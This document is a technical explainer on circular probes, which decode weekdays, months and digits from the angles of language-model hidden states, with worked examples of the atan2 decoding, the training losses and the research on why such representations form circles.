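# Circular probes: reading cyclic and numerical values from the angles of neural network hidden states

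## What an angle-based probe reads

A circular probe is a small model that reads a value, such as a weekday or a decimal digit, from a neural network's hidden states. It maps each hidden state to a point on a plane and takes the value from the point's angle around the centre. The point's distance from the centre doesn't matter, just as the length of a clock's hour hand doesn't affect the hour it shows. The method suits values that language models arrange roughly in a ring, of which weekdays, months and digits are the best known.

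The name "circular probe" comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (May 2024), in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues fitted such probes to weekdays and months. They wanted to find the plane in which a model represents the weekday so that they could alter the weekday, and they did not need to convert angles back into days. Levy and Geva added that conversion in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (October 2024), where they read numbers one digit at a time. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan applied the probes to sums in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (July 2025), reading the leading digit of an answer before the model had written it.

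### Hidden states

Language models process text as tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a number. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B uses one token per digit, so 375 is one token in Llama 3 8B and three in Mistral 7B.

All of these models are transformers. A transformer starts with one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction for every vector and adds it to that vector. The running total for a token is the residual stream, which Sun and colleagues define as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. A hidden state is the vector that a network holds for one token at one layer. In a transformer, it is usually the residual stream at that layer.

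A researcher who wants to read a value has to choose which hidden state to probe. Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model that Sun and colleagues studied, has 26 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 260 hidden states, each with more than two thousand entries. In these models, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a probe placed too early in the prompt can't read the value. Engels and colleagues read the weekday at its own token, in prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Levy and Geva read a number at its last token. In both cases, the value is already in the input. Sun and colleagues used the equals sign in prompts like "327+471=", the last position before the answer, to read a value the model has yet to produce.

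The layer is easier to choose, because researchers can pick it after testing the probes. Levy and Geva fitted a separate probe at every layer and compared the scores, as did Sun and colleagues. In Levy and Geva's tests, probes on the first three layers scored poorly. When a number is split into several tokens, the last token's hidden state reflects the whole number only after a few layers of processing.

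### Probes, held-out examples and PCA

A circular probe is one kind of probe, a small model that predicts a property of the input from a network's hidden states. Belinkov (2021) describes the common set-up in the review *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers first train the network under study and then keep it fixed. They run it on examples for which some property is known, store the hidden states, and train the probe, a much smaller model, to predict the property from them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to test whether properties such as a word's syntactic category or the length of a sentence could be predicted from a layer's vectors.

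A probe has to be tested on examples it was not trained on. The weekday task of Engels and colleagues has only 49 prompts (seven days times seven durations), while a hidden state in the models they used has thousands of entries. With so many weights and so few examples, some weighted sum of the entries will almost always reproduce all 49 labels exactly, even if the labels are shuffled, so a perfect score on the training examples is worthless. Levy and Geva accordingly trained on 1,800 numbers and held out 200, and Sun and colleagues held out 240 of their 800 additions.

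Holding examples back helps only if they are separate from the training examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes many hidden states from each written-out chain of reasoning, and states from the same chain are very similar, so it splits its data by question to ensure that no probe is tested on a chain it was trained on. Another check, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, it has been memorizing. Passing both tests shows that the value can be read from the hidden state, but not that the network uses it.

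Much of this work also relies on principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Keeping the first two directions gives a two-dimensional plot of data that has thousands of dimensions. Barez and colleagues trace its use on hidden states back to Elman, who in 1991 followed a small recurrent network through a sentence word by word. Sun and colleagues made such plots for Gemma 2 2B and coloured each point by the hundreds digit of the correct sum. The points showed no order at layer 15, but at layer 25 they formed a cluster for each digit, and the clusters lay in a ring.

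PCA can also shorten the hidden state before a probe is fitted to it. Engels and colleagues kept five directions, so a circular probe needs only ten weights instead of several thousand and has much more difficulty memorizing 49 prompts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model adds weekdays, months and hours, calls this approach particularly effective for small datasets.

PCA and a probe can pick out different planes. PCA finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and these may not encode the property in question. In Llama 3 8B, the hundreds digit dominates the PCA projection, and Levy and Geva saw the tens digits form a ring only after averaging the hidden states of all numbers that share a tens digit. A probe uses labels to search for the plane that encodes the property, even if that plane accounts for little of the overall variance.

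### From a hidden state to a weekday

Let x be the hidden state and p the period, which is the number of values in the cycle. The period is 7 for weekdays, 12 for months and 10 for a decimal digit. The probe reads the value in three steps.

1. The probe has two weight vectors, u and v, each as long as x. Multiplying x by each of them entry by entry and adding up gives two numbers, c = u · x and s = v · x. These are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point (c, s).
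2. The function atan2 gives the angle of that point, θ = atan2(s, c), measured anticlockwise from the horizontal axis.
3. Multiplying θ by p/360 (or by p/2π if the angle is in radians) turns it into a number of steps, and rounding gives the value. A result of p counts as 0, because a full turn leads back to the start.

Training sets only the vectors u and v. They span the probe plane, a two-dimensional subspace of a hidden-state space with thousands of dimensions. Any part of the hidden state perpendicular to both vectors has no effect on c and s, so two hidden states with the same c and s give the same reading even if they differ in nearly every other respect.

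The second step needs atan2 because the ordinary arctangent uses only the ratio s/c, which is the same for two points on exactly opposite sides of the centre. The atan2 function also uses the signs of both coordinates, so it covers the full circle. *ANGLE* (2026), a statistics paper on predicting directions, gives the usual definition, under which the result lies between −180 and 180 degrees and is undefined for a point exactly at the centre. To get an angle between 0 and 360 degrees, Levy and Geva add a full turn to any negative result.

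For weekdays, with Monday as 0, each day takes up 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees. The table shows where the ideal point for each day lies and which angles a probe rounds to that day.

| Day | Steps | Ideal angle | Ideal point (c, s) | Angles read as this day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0.0° | (1.00, 0.00) | 334.3° to 25.7° |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | 25.7° to 77.1° |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | 77.1° to 128.6° |
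| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | 128.6° to 180.0° |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | 180.0° to 231.4° |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | 231.4° to 282.9° |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | 282.9° to 334.3° |

Suppose the two weighted sums for a hidden state are c = −0.85 and s = 0.50. The point lies above and to the left of the centre, at about 149.5 degrees. Dividing by 51.4 gives 2.9 steps, which rounds to 3, so the reading is Thursday. The point is about five degrees from the ideal angle for Thursday and about 21 degrees from the border with Wednesday. The plain arctangent of 0.50/(−0.85) would have given −30.5 degrees, which is equivalent to 329.5 degrees, and the reading would have been Sunday.

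Monday is the only day whose range of angles crosses the wrap-around point, where 360 degrees meets 0. An angle of 350 degrees is 6.8 steps, which rounds to 7. Seven steps make a full week, so the result is Monday again.

The calculation doesn't use the example point's distance from the centre, which is √(0.85² + 0.50²), or about 0.99. Doubling both coordinates gives (−1.70, 1.00), which is twice as far out but still at 149.5 degrees, and shrinking them to a fifth gives (−0.17, 0.10), which is also Thursday. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how different language models come to represent numbers, uses a later version of the method that removes distance explicitly. Its circular probe first moves every point onto a circle of radius one, then picks the nearest of the evenly spaced marks on that circle.

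A smaller radius makes the reading less reliable. A disturbance that moves the original point sideways by 0.1 changes its angle by about six degrees, which leaves the day the same. The same disturbance changes the shrunken point's angle by about 27 degrees, enough to turn Thursday into Wednesday. The radius can also carry information that a circular probe discards. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Engels and colleagues found that the distance from the centre of the weekday ring follows a separate quantity, which they call intensity.

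### Cyclic values, ordered values and whole numbers

Weekdays and months are cyclic because Sunday leads to Monday and December to January. The units digit of a number is also cyclic, since counting takes it from 9 back to 0. A circle suits these values because it places each one next to the values that come before and after it, including the last next to the first. An angle can also represent a continuous value. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) follows an angle through the hidden states of speech models and compares it with the fraction of a spoken word that has elapsed, where an ideal word would take one full turn. In this case the angle is the reading and does not need to be rounded to a whole step.

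Other values, such as sizes from tiny to huge, have an order but no cycle. A circle can still represent them if they occupy an arc and leave a gap between the two ends, but the wrap-around point then has no meaning, and a small error there can turn the largest value into the smallest.

The hundreds digits that Sun and colleagues probed are of this kind, although their probe uses a period of 10. Both numbers in each addition have three digits and every sum stays below 1,000, so the hundreds digit of the correct answer runs only from 2 to 9. At 36 degrees per digit, these values span the arc from 72 to 324 degrees and leave the remaining 108 degrees empty. The probe's accuracy is good evidence that an angle can separate eight ordered digits, but it cannot show that the digits form a closed circle, because the probe never has to place a 9 next to a 0. This limit comes from the data Sun and colleagues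 used. In a set of numbers that runs past 1,000, such as Levy and Geva's, the hundreds digit also goes from 9 to 0.

Whole numbers are harder to read from a single circle because there are so many of them. If 2,000 numbers shared one circle, each would get only 0.18 degrees, and a slight disturbance would change the reading. Levy and Geva therefore use a separate probe for each digit. To read 375, they find three angles in three planes, one each for the 3, the 7 and the 5, and join the resulting digits. Each probe works like the weekday probe above, but with a period of 10.

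Circular probes, which read a single value from a single hidden state, are easy to confuse with polar probes, which compare the hidden states of two words or entities. A polar probe uses the distance between the two states to detect whether a relation exists, and the direction from one to the other to identify its type. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduced polar probes to read grammatical relations between words, and *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) extended them to relations such as kinship and spatial position.

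## Why cyclic and ordered values form circles, arcs and helices

A circle keeps Sunday next to Monday and also turns addition into rotation. Moving two days forward is a turn of 102.9 degrees from any starting day, and a turn that passes Sunday continues into the next week. If the weekdays were on a line, a network would have to add 2 and then subtract 7 whenever the total went past Sunday.

### Addition as rotation

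A network can turn a point by a fixed angle using weighted sums of its two coordinates. If the number of days varies from prompt to prompt, the network has to add two angles, and it can do this without computing either of them. Suppose A is the angle for the starting day and B the angle for the number of days. The angle-addition formulas give the coordinates of the result:

- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
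- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For example, we can use the two formulas to find the day four days after Friday. Friday is four steps after Monday, so Friday and the four-day shift have the same angle, 205.7 degrees, and the same point, (−0.90, −0.43). The first formula gives 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 and the second gives 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78, which are the coordinates of Tuesday.

Weekday sums are a case of modular addition, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They then worked out its method from its weights. The training data held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but needed about 10,000 passes through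 them before it could answer the rest, a delay researchers call grokking. The trained network adds angles in three steps.

1. It turns each input number into points on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, counting through all 113 numbers takes k full turns, so the number a has the angle 360 × ka/113 degrees.
2. On each circle, it multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs and combines the products as in the formulas above. The result is the point for a + b.
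3. It scores every possible answer c by adding up, over all the circles, the cosine of the angle between c and a + b. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

This network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, eight steps make nearly a full turn, so an answer that is too large by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. If all five circles have equal weight, its cosines add up to about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

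Nanda and colleagues found that five cosines of this form account for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others, so this network relies on the circles to produce its answers.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. However, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. All of these networks learned only arithmetic, so they don't show whether a model trained on ordinary text would form circles too.

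### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such circles in language models without choosing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many vectors at once. They used existing autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 and trained their own for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B.

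The autoencoder is more likely to represent a circle with many dictionary vectors that point to different places around it than with just two that span its plane. With only two, most points would need both, which the penalty discourages. Many of the vectors around the circle point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They then rebuilt the hidden states from each group's vectors alone and applied PCA to the result.

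In GPT-2, this produced rings of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, it produced rings of weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues also ranked 1,000 GPT-2 groups automatically, using two measures. The first tested whether the two coordinates of a plot vary independently, as latitude and longitude do. The second tested whether the points gather in a narrow band, which would suggest separate features that rarely occur together. In a true ring, the coordinates depend on each other and the points do not gather in a narrow band. The three GPT-2 rings ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. Engels and colleagues could identify a meaning for few of the other groups, and they could not tell whether such features are rare or their search was too weak.

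The rings usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component follows intensity, which also sets a point's distance from the centre. Engels and colleagues therefore compare the full shape to a cone, in which points with higher intensity lie farther along the axis and farther from it. A plot of the first two components would show this cone from the side and hide the ring. In the hidden states of their weekday and month prompts, however, the ring often appears in the first two components.

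A two-dimensional plot also hides some of the shape. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral 7B's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions and found that both loops rise and fall along the third. The circle that a probe reads is one flat projection of such a loop.

Engels and colleagues tested whether positions between two weekdays on the ring represent times between those days, or whether the ring is only seven unrelated labels in order. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 hidden states onto the plane where the weekday names alone form a ring. The "very early" points shifted towards the previous day and the "very late" points towards the next, and "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. This suggests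 that the angle follows continuous time, though the evidence is a plot of a few phrases, with no measure of how accurately an angle gives the time of day.

### Arcs and helices for ordered values

Ordered values that don't cycle need a gap between their two ends. On half a circle, the smallest and largest values lie at opposite ends of a diameter. One coordinate decreases from 1 to −1 along the arc, so a single weighted sum can put all the values in order. This stops working once the arc extends past 180 degrees, because the projection onto any direction in the plane reverses somewhere along the arc.

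Numbers in GPT-2 are one example of an arc. Hanna and colleagues, cited by Engels and colleagues, found a U-shape in the hidden states for numbers between 0 and 100. But they showed this only for one kind of prompt, and they found that the model's output did not depend on the shape.

The GPT-2 years are a better example of an open curve than of a ring, although they look like a ring in two dimensions. Modell and colleagues took the same hidden states and measured each year's position along the curve, starting from 1900. The order almost exactly matched the calendar, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart. Distances along the curve fitted the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released, with a correlation of 0.99.

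Uneven spacing can cause problems for a probe that reads angles. On the logarithmic scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the middle of the curve falls at about 1970. To give each year an equal share of the angle, a probe would have to stretch one end of the curve and squeeze the other, and a linear map to a plane may not be able to do that. Weekdays and digits don't have this problem if their points are evenly spaced.

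Ordered values can also follow a curve that bends through more than two dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes one such curve in a language model that counts characters to break lines in the right place. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) groups this curve with the one for years. Both are one-dimensional paths with ripples, and the model counts up or down by moving along them.

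A helix combines a cycle with an order. On a spiral staircase with ten steps to a turn, steps 10 and 20 have the same angle but different heights, so the angle gives the units digit and the height distinguishes the two numbers. Yedidia discovered in 2023 that the vectors marking each token's position in GPT-2 form a helix. Researchers have since described whole numbers in language models similarly, as circles of several periods around one straight line.

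### Where the shapes come from

Modell and colleagues treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them. The distance between two dates, for example, is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the year. They assume that each value has its own direction in hidden-state space and that a small change in the value changes the direction only slightly. These assumptions imply that the representation has the same topology as the concept, so dates must form a closed loop and years an open curve, although either can bend and stretch.

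The second assumption is that the cosine similarity of nearby values falls as the distance between them grows. If this holds, the length of a path along the curve is proportional to the length of the matching path through the values. Modell and colleagues tested this on an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors. For dates of the year, distances along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with distances in the calendar. For years, the distances matched only on the logarithmic scale, which shows that a model's distances can differ from the obvious ones. The theory does not explain why training would produce such a smooth arrangement.

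Karkada and colleagues attribute these shapes to a pattern in the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February, for example, should appear together about as often as July and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount barely changes how often they appear together.

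Their proof concerns word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from such co-occurrences. Write Pᵢ for the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ for the frequency with which words i and j appear together. These models approximately learn the main components of a table with the entries

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which are positive when two words meet more often than chance would predict. With translation symmetry, each row of the month table is the row above it shifted by one place. The components of any such table are waves of the form cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12), where m is the month and k is the number of cycles per year.

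For k = 1, the cosine and sine trace a circle with one turn per year. Higher values of k give faster waves. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as Karkada and colleagues found for months and years, the faster waves also have smaller amplitudes. This explains why the first two principal components show a circle and why the loop bends when a third is plotted.

The same argument gives a different shape for ordered values. Years have two ends, so their slowest wave completes between half a cycle and a full cycle over the whole range. Together with the next wave, it traces a loop with a gap, and the faster waves add the ripples. A two-dimensional plot of years can therefore look like a ring of months, even though the first and last years do not join.

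The months can form a circle even without data on how often they appear with one another. Karkada and colleagues deleted all month-to-month entries from a table of word co-occurrences in English Wikipedia, then computed new vectors with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supply the missing information because their use varies with the season. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

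In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the month analysis on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. How far apart two months are in the year by itself explained 87% of the variation in the month table. Neighbouring months were a median of 31 degrees apart on the first circle, compared with an ideal of 30. Storan and colleagues also extended the proof to other symmetries and found that stars and other celestial objects follow the pattern expected for points on a sphere.

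In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found a month circle in an even simpler network, an autoencoder trained to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. The network had only 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 possible words, so words had to share directions. Sharing does little harm when the words tend to occur together, because "December", for example, can then help to reconstruct "Christmas". The circle appeared both in the data and in the learned weights. When the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the month vectors moved towards right angles with one another and the circle disappeared.

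Correlations between features cannot explain the circles in modular addition, where every pair of numbers appears exactly once and no two numbers are correlated. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature represents whether something is present, such as the word "December", and these features form a circle only if their correlations arrange them that way. A value-coding feature represents a quantity that a computation requires, such as a sine or cosine. In a modular addition network, keeping only the sine and cosine directions left accuracy at 94%, and removing them reduced it to 3%.

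Correlations in text are enough to produce the month circle, so its presence in a language model is weak evidence that the model calculates with it. GPT-2 has clear rings of weekdays and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of their 49 weekday questions and 10 of their 144 month questions correctly. Mistral 7B, which has similar rings, answered 31 and 125 correctly. Even correct answers don't prove that a model calculates with the circle, since *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that a Llama model adds months in base 10.

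For digits, Levy and Geva suggest another possible cause, which they did not test. Text often calls for the separate digits of a number, which would push a model towards base 10. Storing digits separately also protects them from small errors. If the model stores the whole value, an error of 1% turns 120 into 121, but a digit on its own circle changes only when the angle is off by more than 18 degrees, which is 5% of a full turn.

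### The dispute over the word "linear"

The circles became part of a wider argument about how language models represent concepts. Engels and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as historically combining two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, so a concept has a single direction and its strength is a position along that line. The second is that a hidden state is a sum of a few such representations. Engels and colleagues reject only the first claim, but the title of their paper started a discussion about whether a circle is nonlinear or merely has more than one dimension.

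They have since clarified that their features are linear because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear because this subspace has more than one dimension. The title uses the second sense, as do Levy and Geva when they call their digit circles nonlinear. A circular probe reflects both senses because it finds the two coordinates with weighted sums and needs a nonlinear function, atan2, only to turn them into an angle.

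Defenders of the first claim could answer that a circle is two one-dimensional features, a cosine and a sine. Prieto and colleagues describe modular addition networks in much this way. But Engels and colleagues count two coordinates as separate features only if, after some rotation, they are statistically independent or never occur together. The coordinates of a circle always satisfy c² + s² = 1, so knowing one fixes the other except for its sign, and no rotation changes that. The angle-addition formulas also need both coordinates at once. Still, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, their definition is purely statistical, and a network could in principle treat the two coordinates separately in some other computation.

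The choice of words affects whether readers expect a linear probe to be able to read the value. A linear probe can't do so within the probe plane, because any weighted sum of c and s rises once and falls once during a full turn, so it can't increase all the way from Monday to Sunday. However, the full hidden state may contain more than one circle. Karkada and colleagues proved that a linear probe can combine waves of different frequencies into an approximate straight line, with a squared error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components used. A value can therefore form a circle in one plane and still be readable by a linear probe that uses many other dimensions.

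## Fitting the plane and decoding the angle

Training a circular probe means finding two weight vectors, u and v, that place each hidden state at the angle for its value. The published methods use regression on the two coordinates, regression on the decoded angle, or classification among marks on a circle. They all produce the same kind of probe, but they penalize different mistakes and differ most at the wrap-around point.

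### Regression on the coordinates

Engels and colleagues and Levy and Geva both use least squares. Each value t in a cycle with period p has a target point on a circle of radius one:

circle(t) = [cos(2πt/p), sin(2πt/p)]

Training minimizes the total squared distance between the probe's points and their targets:

Σᵢ (u · xᵢ − cos(2πtᵢ/p))² + (v · xᵢ − sin(2πtᵢ/p))²

The first term contains only u and the second only v, so this is just two ordinary linear regressions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* fits its Fourier probes the same way. Each probe is a pair of regressions that predict the sine and cosine of a number at one chosen period.

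These regressions don't need gradual training, because a formula gives the best weights directly. Let X be the matrix with one hidden state per row, and let Y hold the matching targets in two columns. The weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and the two columns of W are u and v. Setting λ to zero gives plain least squares, which is what Engels and colleagues and Levy and Geva write down. A positive λ gives ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss and therefore favours small weights. If there are fewer examples than entries in a hidden state, XᵀX has no inverse and plain least squares has infinitely many solutions. Ridge regression always has exactly one. The equivalent formula W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y is faster in that case, since it inverts a matrix with one row per example instead of one row per entry.

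The wrap-around point causes no problem here, because the targets for 9 and 0 are as close together as those for 4 and 5. Suppose the correct digit is 0 and the probe maps a hidden state to 356.4 degrees on the unit circle. That point is 3.6 degrees from the target, a tenth of the step between adjacent digits, so its squared distance from the target is 0.004, the same as for a point at 3.6 degrees.

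However, least squares also penalizes errors in the radius, which the decoding step ignores. A point at the right angle but half the radius has a squared error of 0.25. A point at full radius that is 18 degrees off, on the border with the next digit, has a squared error of only 0.10. The fit can therefore be less accurate in angle because it also has to bring the radius closer to one. This is a drawback for shapes like the GPT-2 weekday ring, where the radius varies with intensity.

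Ambiguous hidden states are another problem. *ANGLE* points out that ordinary regression is trained to predict the average of the possible answers, which can be misleading for directions. If a hidden state is equally likely to mean Monday or Wednesday, the point with the lowest expected squared error lies halfway between their targets, at the angle for Tuesday. Only the radius, which is 0.62 instead of 1, shows the ambiguity. For the digits 2 and 7, which are opposite each other, the average is the centre of the circle and has no angle.

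### Regression on the decoded angle

Sun and colleagues decode the angle first and compare the result with the correct digit. Their probe's reading is

ŷ = (10/2π) · atan2(s, c),

with the angle between 0 and 2π. The loss is smooth L1. In its usual form, an error e = ŷ − t costs ½e² if it is smaller than 1 in size and |e| − ½ otherwise, so large errors count for less than they would if squared. No formula gives the best weights for this loss. Sun and colleagues trained the probe for 10,000 passes through the data with AdamW, a standard optimizer that follows the gradient and also shrinks the weights a little at each step.

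This loss ignores the radius, just as the decoding does, but it treats the circle as a line from 0 to 10. When the correct digit is 0 and the angle is 356.4 degrees, the decoded value is 9.9 and the loss is 9.4, although the true error is a tenth of a step. A point opposite 0 on the circle decodes to 5 and has a loss of only 4.5. The gradient also has the wrong sign. The loss falls as the decoded value drops from 9.9 towards 0, so training pushes the point back through 9, 8 and 7 instead of forward by 3.6 degrees.

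This should have little effect on Sun and colleagues' main results, because their sums have hundreds digits from 2 to 9 and the wrap-around point falls in the unused gap between 9 and 2. A hidden state for 9 would have to be off by a full step to cross that point, and one for 2 by two steps. They also tested numbers of up to five digits, where the probes read the first digit of the result, which is never 0. On units digits or weekdays, the same loss would affect every 0 or Monday. A probe could partly avoid the penalty by placing the zeros slightly past the wrap-around point. A reading of 0.3 adds only 0.045 to the loss and still rounds to 0, but this placement shifts the zeros away from their proper position.

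Measuring the error around the circle fixes this. *ANGLE* defines the distance between two angles a and b as the smaller of |a − b| and 2π − |a − b|. Measured in steps, the error is the smaller of |ŷ − t| and p − |ŷ − t|. For the reading of 9.9, the error is 0.1, and the smooth L1 loss drops from 9.4 to 0.005.

### Classification by the nearest mark

The circular probe in *Convergent Evolution* picks the nearest of m evenly spaced marks on a circle. Mark k is at angle 2πk/m. If a hidden state's point is at angle θ, its cosine similarity to mark k is cos(θ − 2πk/m), which is highest for the nearest mark. If there is one mark for each value in the cycle, this gives the same answer as rounding the angle.

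One natural way to train such a probe is with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It turns the similarities into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct value t:

loss = −log [exp(β cos(θ − 2πt/m)) / Σₖ exp(β cos(θ − 2πk/m))]

The scale β is needed because cosines never exceed 1. With ten marks and β = 1, even a point at exactly the right angle gives the correct digit a probability of only 21%. With β = 10, the probability rises to 77%.

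This loss is symmetric around the correct mark, so the wrap-around point has no special effect. The table shows the value of each loss at three angles when the correct digit is 0 and the point has a radius of 1.

| Loss | 3.6° (reads 0.1) | 356.4° (reads 9.9) | 180° (reads 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the target point | 0.004 | 0.004 | 4 |
| Smooth L1 on the reading | 0.005 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
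| Smooth L1 on the circular error | 0.005 | 0.005 | 4.5 |
| Cross-entropy over ten marks, β = 10 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 20.3 |

*Convergent Evolution* applied its probe to the token embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which are the vectors that enter the model's first layer. The probe read the units digit of test numbers with 84% accuracy in a transformer trained on nine-digit addition, but with 11% accuracy in one trained on three-digit addition. Guessing would give 10%. The method therefore doesn't produce a readable circle from just any set of vectors.

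### Gradients near the centre

A loss that depends only on the angle has unstable gradients for points close to the centre. The derivatives of θ = atan2(s, c) with respect to the two coordinates are

∂θ/∂c = −s/r² and ∂θ/∂s = c/r².

The angle's partial derivatives, −s/r² and c/r², form a vector of length √(s² + c²)/r² = 1/r. The gradients for the weights are −(s/r²)x for u and (c/r²)x for v, so they also grow as the point approaches the centre. If two hidden states have the same length and the same error in angle, the one at radius 0.05 changes the weights 20 times as much as the one at radius 1.

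This gives the most influence to the points with the least reliable angles. AdamW only partly corrects for this, because it scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which limits the overall step but leaves the imbalance between examples. The angle is undefined at the centre, so *ANGLE* adds a small numerical correction to its atan2 step to avoid that point.

The gradient is also at right angles to the line from the centre to the point. Doubling both u and v changes no angle, so the loss does not depend on the overall size of the weights. Each step of plain gradient descent still makes the weights slightly larger, just as a step along a tangent leads away from a circle. As the weights grow, the radii grow with them and the updates shrink. AdamW's weight decay works against this growth.

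Least squares avoids these difficulties because its loss is a smooth function of c and s, even at the centre. Its solution is also a good starting point for training on the angle, because it tends to place points nearer to a radius of one, whereas small random weights would place them all close to the centre.

### The position of the origin

The probe measures angles around the point where c and s are both zero, which may not be the centre of the ring. A typical hidden state is the sum of the mean m, which all examples share, and a part that varies with the value. Without a correction, the ring's centre lies at (u · m, v · m) in the probe plane.

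A moderate offset can cause many errors. If the centre of a perfect ring of ten digits with radius 1 moves 0.5 towards the digit 0, the ring still surrounds the origin and the digits stay in order, but most of their angles shift towards that of 0. The point for 2 moves from 72 to 49.6 degrees, which is 1.4 steps, so the probe reads it as 1. It also reads 3 and 4 as 2 and 3, and 6, 7 and 8 as 7, 8 and 9, so six of the ten readings are wrong even without noise. If the centre moves by 3, the origin is outside the ring and all ten digits lie within 19.5 degrees of the same direction.

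Two corrections are common. One is to subtract the mean of the training examples from every hidden state. The other is to add a trainable constant, called a bias, to each coordinate, so that c = u · x + b₁ and s = v · x + b₂. *Arithmetic in the Wild* includes these biases in its Fourier probes. The circular probes of Engels and colleagues, Levy and Geva, and Sun and colleagues have no bias in their formulas, although Sun and colleagues included one in the linear probe they used for comparison.

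A probe without either correction can still work by using the mean in place of the missing bias. If the examples have similar components along m, adding a small multiple of m to u raises c by nearly the same amount for all of them. A probe with thousands of weights can usually do this and still fit the ring well, but a probe that uses only a few principal components may fit it less well.

Subtracting the mean is not quite enough when the values don't cover the cycle evenly. In a set with equal numbers of each digit from 2 to 9, the average target is 0.24 away from the centre, because there are no zeros or ones to balance the others. A probe without a bias has an average output of exactly zero on the centred training examples, so it needs a bias to match that average.

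Both corrections use the mean of the training prompts. If a new prompt format has a different mean, the whole ring can move in the plane, which can change the readings even though the ring keeps its shape. Recomputing the mean on the new prompts shows whether this has happened.

### More weights than examples

Like the 49 weekday prompts, two other datasets have fewer examples than weights. For each coordinate, Levy and Geva fitted 4,096 weights to 1,800 numbers, and Sun and colleagues fitted 2,304 weights to 560 additions. A perfect fit to the training examples is therefore not evidence of a circle in either study. Levy and Geva's probes could have fitted their training numbers perfectly in any base, but the base-10 probes were by far the most accurate on held-out numbers.

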